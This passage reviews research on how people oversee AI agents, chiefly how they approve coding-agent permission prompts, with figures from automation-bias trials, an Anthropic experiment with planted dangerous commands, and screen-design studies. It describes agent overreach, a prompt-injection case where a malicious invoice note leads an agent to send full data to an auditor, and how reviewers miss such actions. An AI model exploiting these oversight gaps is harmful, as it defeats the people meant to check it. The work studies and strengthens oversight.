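Researchers have since run similar experiments with working language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial run in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, could use ordinary reference material, and could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o,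 an OpenAI model released in 2024. Half of them received the recommendations unchanged, and the other half received a version in which the researchers had inserted errors for three of the six cases.

Three physicians scored the diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each response came from. The average score was 84.9% with unchanged recommendations and 73.3% with the faulty set, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The participating physicians put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases with unchanged recommendations and in 76.1% with the faulty set.

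These averages include three cases where both groups saw sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the physicians with faulty advice were right on about 62% of the cases where the advice was wrong. They must then have rejected or ignored many of the errors, but they still did much worse than colleagues with good advice. The trial had no group without AI, so part of the gap may be the benefit of correct advice, and it is unclear whether faulty advice was worse than no advice.

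Effort also affects how people handle suggestions from current AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work, and people with a more favourable attitude to AI also corrected fewer. The inspection formula includes the effort of checking a suggestion, but in this experiment the effort of correcting it mattered too. Similarly, a developer who refuses a command may have to work out what the agent should do instead, but can approve it by pressing one key.

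More research by the reviewer does not reliably solve the problem either. In the main experiment in *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), people judged an AI system's answers and then looked for evidence online. They became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. These participants had time and sources independent of the AI, which should help a reviewer, but people who already lean towards an answer may search for support and stop when they find some. This is less likely when someone checks a database address, because the address either matches production or it doesn't.

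### When people rely too little

Reviewers can also fail to benefit from good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomised physicians to use conventional resources with or without a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that, among the 50 participants, the median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model working alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

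Distrust may explain this result, or the physicians may not have known how to get good answers from the model. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that other recent work suggests larger benefits when doctors are trained in AI. The physicians in the Pakistani trial had such training and still became less accurate when the advice was faulty. Training may make people more willing to use a model without making them much better at telling when it is wrong, though the two trials differ in too many ways to settle this.

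In the Goh trial, doctors under-relied on a model that took effort to use, since they had to question it and weigh its answers against their own. The equivalent error at a permission prompt is a false refusal, where a developer rejects a good suggestion. False refusals should be less common than under-reliance was in the trial, because refusing a prompt takes more effort than accepting it.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real clinics, looked for signs that doctors were adopting a chatbot's assessments by comparing the notes of doctors who had its help with those of doctors who did not. An automatic classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, and the researchers found no significant differences in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment plans. This is good evidence that the doctors did not copy the chatbot's text wholesale.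 It is weaker evidence that they would catch its mistakes, because the comparison did not single out cases where the chatbot was wrong, and a doctor who agrees with a correct assessment would write much the same note without it.

Expertise has mixed effects. In the Dratsch experiment, wrong suggestions lowered accuracy by 37 percentage points among the most experienced radiologists and by 60 among the least experienced. Requarth (2026), in *Why expertise won’t protect you from AI’s influence*, describes an older study in which 50 professionals read mammograms with and without computer-aided detection. The six most skilled readers became worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used the tool. The more skilled a reader is, the more accuracy they can lose by deferring to a weaker tool. Requarth also cites an experiment with law school admission questions in which people who knew more about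 AI were more confident in their performance but judged it less accurately.

Seeing a system fail can lead people to resume some checking. In the 1993 experiment, people whose automation varied in reliability noticed more of its failures than people whose automation was constant, even though the varying automation was unreliable only half of the time. The constant conditions included consistently poor automation, so a high error rate may not keep people alert if they get used to it. Skitka's students had seen enough errors to underrate their aid, but they still followed its false instructions.

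Alberdi (2009) argues that the term "over-reliance" can misdescribe why people make errors with computer aids, and so lead to the wrong remedy. The usual remedies, training and new procedures, do not address all the causes. A student who follows a false instruction may trust the aid too much, but may also have been watching the joystick task when the instruction appeared. In the second case, telling the student to be more sceptical would not give them more time to check the gauges.

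### What carries over to an incidental approver

A developer who allows a bad command makes an error of commission. If the agent does damage without asking and the developer doesn't notice it in the output, that is an error of omission. Permission prompts can reduce errors of omission by drawing attention to an action, but they do much less to reduce errors of commission, which were more common in both of Skitka's experiments.

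The multitasking experiments most closely match a developer's working conditions, because participants had to do other tasks while they checked the automation. In the 1993 experiment, people who only had to monitor did well whatever the automation was like. Dedicated reviewers may therefore perform better in studies than a developer would in the middle of a task.

Skitka's students were in some ways at a disadvantage compared with a developer. They had practised for ten minutes and were earning course credit, while a developer may know the system well and have to repair it. They also had to respond before a gauge returned to normal after ten seconds, whereas a permission prompt usually stays open until answered. However, the students' evidence was always correct and in view, while a developer may have to leave the prompt and open a configuration file to find out which database a command will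 reach.

The catch rates in these experiments can't be applied to the approval of an agent's actions. The aid in Skitka's first experiment failed on 12% of events, the suggestions in the Dratsch experiment were wrong in 30% of the cases after the trust-building ones, and the faulty set in the 2025 trial was wrong in half. An agent that failed so often would soon lose its users. The low-prevalence effect suggests that people would catch a smaller share of much rarer failures, but few search experiments have used targets rarer than 1%, and their participants looked for objects and letters rather than judging what a command would do.

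A closer test of incidental approval would give participants their own work to finish and have an agent interrupt them with requests, only a few of which are bad. The experimenters would also have to avoid telling participants beforehand that approvals were being measured, since participants who know that will treat checking as the task.

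## Controlled tests of people approving agent commands

A study that Anthropic published in August 2026 comes close to a controlled test of people approving agent commands. Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and answered permission prompts as they appeared. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the command did no damage.

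The testers refused the command in 143 sessions, or 13.6%, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. The classifier that reviews actions in auto mode blocked the same commands in 937 cases, or 89%.

In most respects these testers were incidental approvers. They had a coding task to finish, the prompts interrupted it, and nobody had asked them to look for dangerous commands. Anthropic's result is therefore weak evidence about a named reviewer who has criteria and time. The 80 volunteers in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), by contrast, had the job of approving or denying an agent's actions.

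Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more other prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Habituation and approval fatigue both predict a decline like the testers'. Their late-session refusal rate was only slightly higher than the roughly 3% at which Claude Code users refuse ordinary prompts, even though the commands were clearly dangerous.

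Some of the decline may reflect differences between testers. A tester who got through 50 prompts may have read less from the start than one who answered 15 in the same time. Anthropic does not say whether it placed the dangerous command at random, or how many testers saw it late.

The company also gives no false refusal rate for this test, and a reviewer who blocked everything would have scored 100%. Indiscriminate blocking is unlikely to explain the classifier's 89%, since an earlier version allowed 99.6% of ordinary actions.

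### What the testers added to the classifier

Anthropic reports that the classifier stopped 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers stopped 6 that the classifier allowed. By subtraction, both stopped 137 commands (143 − 6), and neither stopped 110 (1,053 − 800 − 6 − 137).

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
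| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If each command had needed approval from both, they would have stopped 943. Adding the human would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%, and the testers would still have had to answer every prompt.

The gain is small partly because people and the classifier tended to miss the same commands. Testers refused 14.6% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5.2% of the 116 that it allowed. If their mistakes had been unrelated, the testers would have refused about 16 of those 116, and the combined catch rate would have been 90.5%. Some commands were probably hard for both to recognise. Anthropic does not say how many different commands it used. If it used only a few, one or two could account for most of the 116, and the overlap might be quite different with another set.

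The calculation also assumes that the person answers every prompt. Someone who saw only a few selected actions, and had time to investigate them, might do much better. If that person stopped half of the 116, the combined rate would be 94.5%. Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. This is sensible if people check more carefully when a live system is at risk, which the experiment did not test.

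### How the conditions may have affected the result

The testers were not working in their own code, and losing the test environment would hardly have affected them. Their share of the loss in the inspection formula was therefore close to zero, which probably made them catch fewer commands than developers would in a system they cared about. Some may even have read and understood the command, then approved it because it could do no real harm. The vendor recorded only whether testers approved, so the results do not distinguish these people from those who never read the command.

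Other research supports the idea that stakes matter. Salerno and colleagues found that how closely practitioners oversee agents depends on risk, task complexity, trust and time pressure. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, quote a participant who put in less effort because the programming tasks "felt low stakes". But people may overstate how carefully they check, as the pilots in the flight simulator did. Low stakes also can't explain why testers refused fewer commands later in a session, because the stakes were the same throughout.

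Some developers also have little to lose. In a forum thread started by the user eicker, one commenter claims to approve everything because it is "not my money" and "not my responsibility". An anonymous comment is weak evidence of how common this attitude is, but an employee who holds it has much the same incentives as a paid tester.

Working in unfamiliar code probably lowered the catch rate too, though by less than it would have for ambiguous commands, because the planted ones were clearly dangerous.

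Knowing that they were being evaluated could have made the testers read more carefully. It could also have made them less careful, if they assumed that the researchers had made everything safe or hurried to finish the task they thought the study was about.

Each tester got only one planted command, and for most testers it was one of dozens of prompts. This is more realistic than the experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), where 7 of each participant's 18 actions were overreach. Dangerous commands may be even rarer in everyday work. If so, the low-prevalence effect suggests that 13.6% is too high for an equally careful developer.

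Because each tester saw only one command, it is also unclear how the catch rate varies between people. Every tester might have about a one-in-seven chance of catching a dangerous command, or about a seventh of them might catch nearly every one. In the second case, a company could greatly improve its approvals by choosing those people as approvers.

The planted commands were probably easier to catch than real overreach, because a swapped-in command may not fit what the agent was doing, while real overreach often looks like a reasonable next step. This could also have helped the classifier. *Measuring the Permission Gate* tested auto mode on tasks where the user's intent was clear but the permitted scope was ambiguous, and found that it missed substantially more than Anthropic had reported, particularly because it did not monitor file edits. That evaluation predates the August study, and Anthropic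 has since changed the classifier. Even so, the 89% figure applies to clearly dangerous commands and is probably too high for ambiguous ones.

Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome. It had argued in its March account of auto mode that people stop looking closely at what they approve, and it announced the new default in the same article as the experiment. The company could have favoured the classifier without falsifying anything, for instance by planting the kinds of command that the classifier was built to block. An outside vendor ran the sessions, which reduces some of this risk, but the vendor worked for Anthropic.

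These biases would have to be very large to reverse the result, because people would need to catch about six and a half times as many commands to match the classifier. If working in their own code tripled their catch rate, they would still stop only 41%. It is therefore much more certain that the classifier catches more than people do than that people catch exactly 13.6%, at least for clearly dangerous commands and prompts like these.

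Outside critics have concentrated on matters other than how Anthropic tested people. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI tools, did not question the method in a blog post the next day. He accepted that constant approval requests do not produce safe behaviour, but pointed out that the classifier still missed 11% of the commands. He also asked for independent confirmation of a separate claim, that auto mode resists malicious instructions hidden in material the agent reads.

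In the forum thread, one commenter asked whether Anthropic had picked people who don't check carefully, and another mocked the company for citing Claude's ability to catch its own errors as a reason to use Claude. Neither Willison nor these commenters discussed the testers' low stakes or the single planted command. eicker objected that people's failure to spot dangerous prompts is no reason to remove them from the process. The experiment can't resolve this objection because it compared the classifier with people using one kind of prompt and did not test improved versions.

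### When people have time and tools to check

Dissanayake and colleagues gave people much better conditions for finding an agent's mistakes. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python skills each used a coding agent for six short programming tasks. The agent edited the file directly, so participants reviewed its work afterwards instead of approving individual commands. They could read the requirements, run the code on their own examples and question the agent. The instructions warned them that the automated checks covered only basic functions.

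In two of the six tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the checks did not reveal. Participants fixed 28 of these 71 defects, or 39% (the researchers had no usable result for one task). They handed over defective code in the other 43 cases, and in 34 of those they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Asking reviewers how confident they are is therefore a poor way to find approvals that need another look.

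Participants rarely failed because they did no checking. In 65 of the 71 cases, they did more than run the required checks, but their extra checks often could not have exposed the defect. In one task, the agent's code was meant to total a member's charges but ignored refunds. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal the error, because the balance should be zero, but rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not.

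Participants produced evidence of the defect in 35 cases, recognised it in 30 of those and then fixed it in 26, and they fixed it by other routes in two more cases. People who caught the defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who missed it, but some of the extra time must have gone on the repair.

The 39% is not directly comparable with Anthropic's 13.6%, because two-thirds of the tasks contained some defect and participants had minutes to investigate. The share of silent defects that people fixed also ranged from 8% in one task to 75% in another, so the average depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Anthropic's figure may also depend on which commands it chose.

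Between the two rounds of three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their first solutions had done. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They checked about as often as before but got better at recognising what the evidence meant. This result gives some support for giving reviewers feedback, as a designed workflow would. Practice may explain part of the improvement, and one participant checked more thoroughly after guessing that there "might be a trap". Anthropic's testers encountered only one planted command, so they had no such chance to work out what the study was about.

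Seeing the agent fail had at most a brief effect. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a failure the checks had exposed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the speed of the decline is very uncertain.

*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) reports that people who had not experienced a given failure rated it as less noticeable than people who had. Experience may teach people what to look for, but the comparison may overstate this effect because people who didn't notice their agent's failure would also say they had never experienced it.

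Programming skill seems to help more than familiarity with agents. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects, and the six beginners fixed 17%. People who had used agents more did no better than others. If this holds for permission prompts, a developer who uses an agent every day may be no better at judging them than a colleague who rarely uses one but knows the code.

### Watching an agent use a website

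People can watch on screen as agents that operate graphical interfaces click buttons and fill in forms. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, studied whether watching helps when a website uses *dark patterns*. These are interface designs that steer people into choices they may not want, such as a box already ticked to share their data.

Twenty-two people each did eight tasks alone and oversaw another eight by watching recordings of Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses a web browser. Each task contained one of 16 dark patterns, which the researchers did not mention beforehand. The researchers counted letting the recording play as approval and skipping it as disagreement. Participants had no criteria for judging the agent's actions, but watching it was their only job, so they were closer to appointed monitors than Anthropic's testers were.

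Tang and colleagues write that people were less likely to fall for the manipulation in 14 of the 16 tasks when they supervised the agent than when they worked alone. But their results table shows an improvement in 10 tasks, no change in 4 where everyone had already avoided the manipulation, and a decline in 2. Average avoidance across the tasks rose from 72% to 85% when people supervised the agent.

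That increase is a poor measure of how often people stopped a bad action. When the researchers had earlier tested Operator without supervision, it avoided the dark pattern by itself in 11 of the 16 tasks. If the recordings showed the same behaviour, participants in those tasks needed only to leave the agent alone. In the other five, the unsupervised agent had paused to ask the user. These tasks are a better test of the human, and supervised avoidance in them averaged only 54%:

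| Dark pattern | Avoided by people working alone | Avoided by people supervising Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful default setting | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded question | 45% | 82% |
| Forced disclosure of information | 25% | 50% |
| Disguised information | 20% | 33% |
| Registration that only seems compulsory | 40% | 25% |

Only about eleven people did each task in each condition, so two or three people could account for some of these differences.

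Participants often avoided a dark pattern without recognising it. Many stopped the task because the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. Stopping for this reason protects people from manipulation but may also block harmless actions, and Tang and colleagues did not measure how often it did. Stopping a recording had no consequences for participants, whereas a real user who still wanted the purchase would have to complete it by hand.

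Supervising also narrowed what people looked at. Several participants attended only to the product the agent had selected, and one "did not even see other ones". A person can therefore follow every step an agent takes and still miss a better option on the same page. Eight participants said they switched between the agent's written plan and its actions on the screen, and often missed an action while switching. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice.

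Participants almost always examined an action when the agent explicitly asked them to confirm it, for example before placing an order. They each oversaw only eight short tasks and had no other work to finish, so these requests had little time to become routine.

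## Experiments that changed the reviewer's task or screen

When a company turns an incidental approver into an appointed reviewer, it changes several things at once, including the person's task, what they can see, when they decide and who checks their work. Experiments have mostly varied these one at a time. As in the earlier laboratory studies, nearly all the participants knew they were there to judge or monitor something, so the differences between conditions are a better guide to incidental approval than the catch rates.

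### Making people accountable

An employer can tell people they will have to justify what they approve. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in 2000 with students who used a fallible aid in a simulated flight. Students who had to account for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of omission and commission.

Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, found only one other published study of accountability and automation. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, a small experiment of this kind, 52 students had to identify targets in a simulated combat task. Students whose aid was right 60% of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80% of the time, but this difference disappeared among students whom the experimenters held accountable.

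Professional pilots, however, did not perform significantly differently when Mosier, Skitka and colleagues made some of them accountable during simulated flights. Feeling accountable seemed to matter more. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, report that students and commercial pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. This is only a correlation, and careful people may be more likely to feel accountable. Pilots may already feel so responsible for a flight that an experimenter can add little. If so, formal accountability would have more effect on a developer who sees the agent's work as someone else's problem than on one who already feels responsible for it.

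Wilkins notes that a researcher was present as an authority figure in earlier experiments, and that nobody knows how long the effect lasts. Developers usually answer prompts alone, for months. Wilkins also cites a review of accountability between people, which found that it generally helps most when people learn about it before they decide and do not know their audience. Employees usually do know their audience, and if their manager wants the release out today, they can easily justify approving the agent's command.

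*Misplaced Intuitions in Interventions to Reduce Attractiveness-Based Discrimination* reports two much larger experiments, outside automation, in which accountability did not improve people's sensitivity (the *d′* of signal detection theory). The changes were −0.02 and −0.03 standard deviations. A reward had no reliable effect on sensitivity either, but a delay improved it by 0.21 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.33 in the other. Although the task did not involve agents, the delay result is a reason to test a prompt that makes people wait a few seconds before they can approve.

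### Telling people what to look for

In the experiment with one- and two-person crews, Skitka also varied the training. The experimenters told one group that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and the map, and told a second group that they must. They also required the third group to check, but explained to them that people over-rely on such aids, described errors of omission and commission, and said how to prevent them.

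Out of six false instructions, the first group followed 3.84 on average, the second 3.31 and the third 2.59. The share that participants did not follow was therefore 36% in the first group and 57% in the third. Only the third group differed reliably from the others, and its training did not reduce errors of omission. For half of the participants, the aid also displayed the word "Verify" with every instruction. This made no difference, which suggests that adding a reminder to read carefully may not improve a permission prompt.

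Kupfer and Prassl (2023), in *Check the box! How to deal with automation bias*, found a similar contrast in AI-assisted hiring. They told one group that the system made errors and another that they were responsible for the decision. On one set of detail pages in the first task, the group told about errors averaged 22.1 clicks, compared with 14.5 in the responsibility group and 12.5 in a control group. Individuals varied widely, and clicks measure how much people checked, not how many errors they caught.

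An experiment on code review found the largest effect of an instruction. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 people, most of them professional developers, to review 160 lines of Java that handled registration for a website. The researchers had planted two security flaws in the code. It wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file if a database query failed, and it protected passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break.

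All participants were told to take the review seriously and assume that the code passed its tests. One group received no further guidance. The other three learned that the researchers were interested in security, and two of these groups also received a checklist. The general checklist had 22 items, while the one tailored to this code had seven and covered both flaws.

| Guidance | Reviewers | Found the password in the log | Found the use of MD5 |
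|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Same, with general checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Same, with tailored checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

The instruction raised the catch rate over both flaws from 12% to 54%, or about four and a half times. Braz and colleagues write that it made people eight times more likely to find a flaw, but that figure is a ratio of odds. The effect is still very large for a few sentences of text, and neither checklist reliably added to it.

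The reviewers' explanations help show why. Those without guidance often said they had been thinking about the code's structure or readability. Three thought finding the MD5 flaw was someone else's job, and one of them wrote, "I would assume there would be some separate security assessment." The only person in this group who found the logged password worked at a bank that sent staff warnings about sensitive data in logs.

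Lack of knowledge limited what the instruction could do. Among reviewers who were looking for security problems and still missed the use of MD5, most of those who gave a reason said they lacked the knowledge or experience. An instruction can help a developer who is thinking about a failing test notice that a command deletes a database, but only if the developer already knows what the command does.

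*Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022) summarises an earlier experiment in which developers often missed a common flaw, but many could find it once they knew the code contained one. Employers can't give reviewers such a strong hint, because nobody at work knows in advance which change is bad.

Even the reviewers without guidance had agreed to review code and had nothing else to do, so they were not incidental approvers. They lacked one part of a designed workflow, the criteria, so the experiment isolates the effect of criteria fairly well. But it involved a single review, so it does not show whether the instruction would still work at the hundredth. It also does not show whether people who look for security flaws miss more ordinary bugs. Of the 522 people who opened the study, 357 left before the end, so those who finished were probably more patient than most.

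### Changing what the screen shows

Some harmful actions look harmless however carefully a person reads the approval prompt. Suppose a user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. A malicious note in one document leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send it to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is unremarkable, so the user can recognise the problem only by knowing where the file's contents came from.

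This example comes from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, in which Hossain and colleagues tested four versions of the approval screen. Each of the 80 volunteers used one version and made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe actions:

- The conventional prompt gave a short description of the action.
- The second version added the exact details, such as the file and the recipient.
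- The third added the user's original restrictions and a log of everything the agent had done, in order of time.
- The fourth contained the same facts as the third, but linked the relevant events and stated their combined effect in one place. In the invoice example, it said that the attachment contained material from the raw rows and would go to the auditor. It left the volunteer to decide whether that broke the restriction.

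| Screen | Unsafe actions approved | Catch rate | False refusals | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 55.0% | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 s |
| With exact details | 43.3% | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23.4 s |
| With restrictions and log | 32.5% | 67.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, organised | 24.2% | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. Organising that information reduced unsafe approvals by a further 7.9 percentage points after statistical adjustment, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so the organised screen may be no safer than the log. Reviewers were probably faster with the organised screen, by about five seconds per decision. Only 20 people used each screen, and Hossain and colleagues did not register their analysis in advance.

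The volunteers also became stricter. In the simple signal detection model, their sensitivity rose from about 1.3 with the conventional prompt to about 1.8 with the organised screen, while their criterion for refusing fell from about 0.75 to 0.2. If only their sensitivity had changed, they would have approved about 45% of the unsafe actions. Most of the fall to 24% therefore occurred because they were more willing to refuse, perhaps because the later screens quoted a restriction that gave them a reason to. This willingness also explains why false refusals rose.

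The experiment may overstate what a real user would gain, because the first two screens did not show the restrictions, while someone who had told an agent to send only totals might remember doing so. But a user who approves requests all day could have forgotten, and the reviewer could also be a colleague who never saw the original task.

The organised screen's benefits are smaller relative to its drawbacks when unsafe actions are rare. Suppose that 5 of 1,000 requests are unsafe and that people perform as they did in the experiment. The organised screen would stop 3.8 of the five on average, compared with 2.3 for the conventional prompt. It would also cause 58 more false refusals and take almost five more hours, or about three hours for each additional unsafe action stopped. This would be well worth it for payments or production databases, but few developers would accept it for every command.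 The low-prevalence effect would probably increase the time needed to stop each additional unsafe action.

The organised screen did not help with every kind of problem. When a dependency across several steps made an action unsafe, people approved 7 of 30 requests with either the log or the organised screen. One sentence may be too short to explain a chain of files, each made from the last.

The screen also depends on software that correctly traces where data came from. Hossain and colleagues tested this software separately, without human reviewers. It flagged 107 of 120 violations and raised five false alerts in 120 harmless cases. When it could block actions by itself, successful attacks fell from 52 to 6 in 120 runs with one agent, and from 58 to 7 with another. An organisation with software this good might let it block clear violations and ask a person only about cases where the evidence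 is incomplete.

### Evidence that makes people more confident

Better presentation can also make people more confident in a wrong answer. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied people who checked the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser. They first watched 12 employees of a technology company use it. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer, even though participants could watch the agent, read its steps and take control.

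The researchers then tested three kinds of summary of the agent's work on another 12 people. People found errors least often when the summary was a flowchart of the process. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the agent had followed a "reasonable" process. A sensible plan is weak evidence that the agent carried out each step correctly, but it is easier to judge than the steps themselves. The most successful summary listed what the task required and what the agent had assumed.

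For the final experiment, the researchers built this list into a new screen and linked each item to the screenshots and text behind it. Twelve new participants judged four finished tasks with the ordinary screen and four with the new one. Half of the agent's answers in each set were wrong. Participants took an average of 230 seconds to correctly reject a wrong answer with the new screen and 271 seconds with the ordinary one.

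With the new screen, participants' overall accuracy rose from 72.9% to 77.1%, or two more correct judgements out of 48. They caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each screen, so the whole gain came from rejecting two fewer correct ones. When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. The study had few participants, so the intervals around all of these effects are wide, and the one for confidence barely excludes zero.

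The new screen put a green tick beside each requirement the agent assessed as met, even when that assessment was wrong, which may be why people became more confident. In the invoice experiment, volunteers had evidence that came from a separate recorder and did not rely on the agent's account, and their confidence matched their accuracy better with the organised screen than with the log. The two experiments differ in many other ways, but both fit the argument that a reviewer needs evidence from outside the agent.

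Participants could also open a browser and redo the task, and many did. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest this may have made the results for the two screens more similar. Several participants said they would not make that effort in everyday life, particularly when little was at stake. Incidental approvers are also unlikely to make it, so they would depend more on the screen than these participants did.

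### Setting rules in advance

If people approve too readily when prompted, a company might ask them to decide what to allow before the agent proposes anything. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. Eleven of the agent's 18 actions were necessary for the tasks, and the other seven were overreach, such as reading private messages or posting publicly that the user was travelling.

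One group approved or refused every action. In a second group, an AI model let eight harmless actions through and sent the other ten to the participant. A third group wrote standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

The people who approved each action blocked 59.6% of the overreach, compared with 39.6% for those who wrote rules, an adjusted difference of 20.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The rule writers saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but they did not reliably save time once the time spent writing rules was included.

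Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so the agent still prompted them for approval. They approved 133 of the 199 overreach actions in these prompts (66.8%). Only 15 overreach actions went ahead automatically under an "allow" rule.

Of the 35 participants who set rules, 31 chose "ask" for spending. Nineteen of those 31 approved an unnecessary $25 lounge pass, compared with 11 of the 34 people who had to review every action individually. The choice of rule does not fully explain this difference. Some cautious people may have avoided the prompts by choosing "never", but at most four participants could have done so. People who had written a rule may have felt that they had already dealt with the risk. Yan did not test this explanation, and the groups also differed in how many prompts they saw and when.

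The result is also uncertain because of how people were recruited. Yan first assigned people to the three groups at random, then recruited more people only for the rule-writing group because it was too small. Among the 94 people in the original randomised sample, those who wrote rules blocked 25.0 percentage points less overreach than those who approved each action (95% confidence interval 9.8 to 40.2). The later recruits therefore do not explain the result, but only 16 of the original 94 people wrote rules.

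Firmer rules would have worked better for private information. None of the day's tasks required access to it, so a "never" rule would have blocked two overreach actions without blocking any necessary ones. Only 10 of the 35 participants chose "never". Participants did not know what the agent would propose, and a blanket refusal could easily have stopped something useful. Across the other categories, "never" rules did block 11 necessary actions. People might find it easier to commit to narrower rules, such as allowing messages to one named person.

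Participants also approved some actions that they had said beforehand the agent should never take. In 56 cases, their rule sent such an action back to them as a prompt, and they approved it in 24 of those cases. They may have sensibly changed their minds once they could see the details, or the prompt may have made the action seem like part of the job.

The measured blocking rate also depends on how Yan defines overreach. Thirty of the 34 people who reviewed each action let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight. The task had not requested this call, but many users might welcome it. Excluding that call, this group blocked 68% of the overreach. No real money or messages were at risk, so people may have been more permissive than they would be with their own accounts.

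Seven of the ten prompts shown to the AI-filter group involved overreach, compared with 7 of 18 for people who saw everything. If people catch more bad actions when these are common, the filtered group should have done better, but it blocked 53.9% of them. Sending people fewer, riskier requests may not help much if the prompt does not explain why a request reached them. Participants in all three groups felt about equally in control, so they could not tell from that feeling which design was protecting them.

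### Judging first

A reviewer who sees the AI's answer first may look for reasons to accept it. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* tested a procedure meant to prevent this, in which people had to record their own judgement before seeing the AI's. In its first experiment, 150 people from Spain judged whether defendants were guilty, with support from an AI system that gave wrong assessments. The wrong assessments lowered accuracy more when people saw them first than when they had to record their own judgement first.

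This procedure suits tasks where a person can reach an answer independently, such as reading a scan or marking an essay. It is harder to use with an agent's commands, because a test may have hundreds of reasonable fixes. The developer could still write down the important limits beforehand, for example that the work should touch only the test database, and check each command against them. Judging first also takes more time, and a person who works out every answer independently gains little from the AI.

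### Planting test cases

Airport screening systems insert images of prohibited items into X-rays of ordinary bags, then show officers whether they spotted them. A company that plants bad requests among an agent's real ones, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend, could measure its reviewers' catch rate the same way.

Measuring how often one person catches dangerous commands takes a long time. If the person catches about 14% of them, 100 planted commands would give a margin of error of about seven percentage points, and at two a week the test would take almost a year. Spreading the same 100 commands across a team would give an estimate within days or weeks, but only for the team as a whole. The result would apply to commands like the planted ones, so a company that plants only obvious deletions would learn little about how often reviewers catch subtle overreach.

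Once people know that some requests are planted as tests, checking becomes part of their job, and they are no longer purely incidental approvers. This helps a company that wants better checking, but it is a problem for researchers who want to know how unprepared people behave.

### Adding a second reviewer

Anthropic's paid testers stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands. If two such people checked each command independently and either could stop it, they would catch

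1 − (1 − 0.136)² = 25.4%.

It would take 16 such reviewers to exceed the 89% that the company's classifier caught. Adding reviewers would also increase false refusals. Two people who each refuse 8.3% of harmless requests, as volunteers did with the conventional prompt, would together refuse up to 16.6%.

The 25.4% figure holds only if the two reviewers' errors are unrelated. This is unlikely even if the reviewers never speak to each other, because some commands are harder to recognise than others. Suppose each reviewer catches 60% of the easiest fifth of dangerous commands and 2% of the rest. Each still catches 13.6% overall, but together they catch only 20.0%, because the second reviewer mostly stops commands that the first has already caught. If they always missed the same commands, the second reviewer would add nothing.

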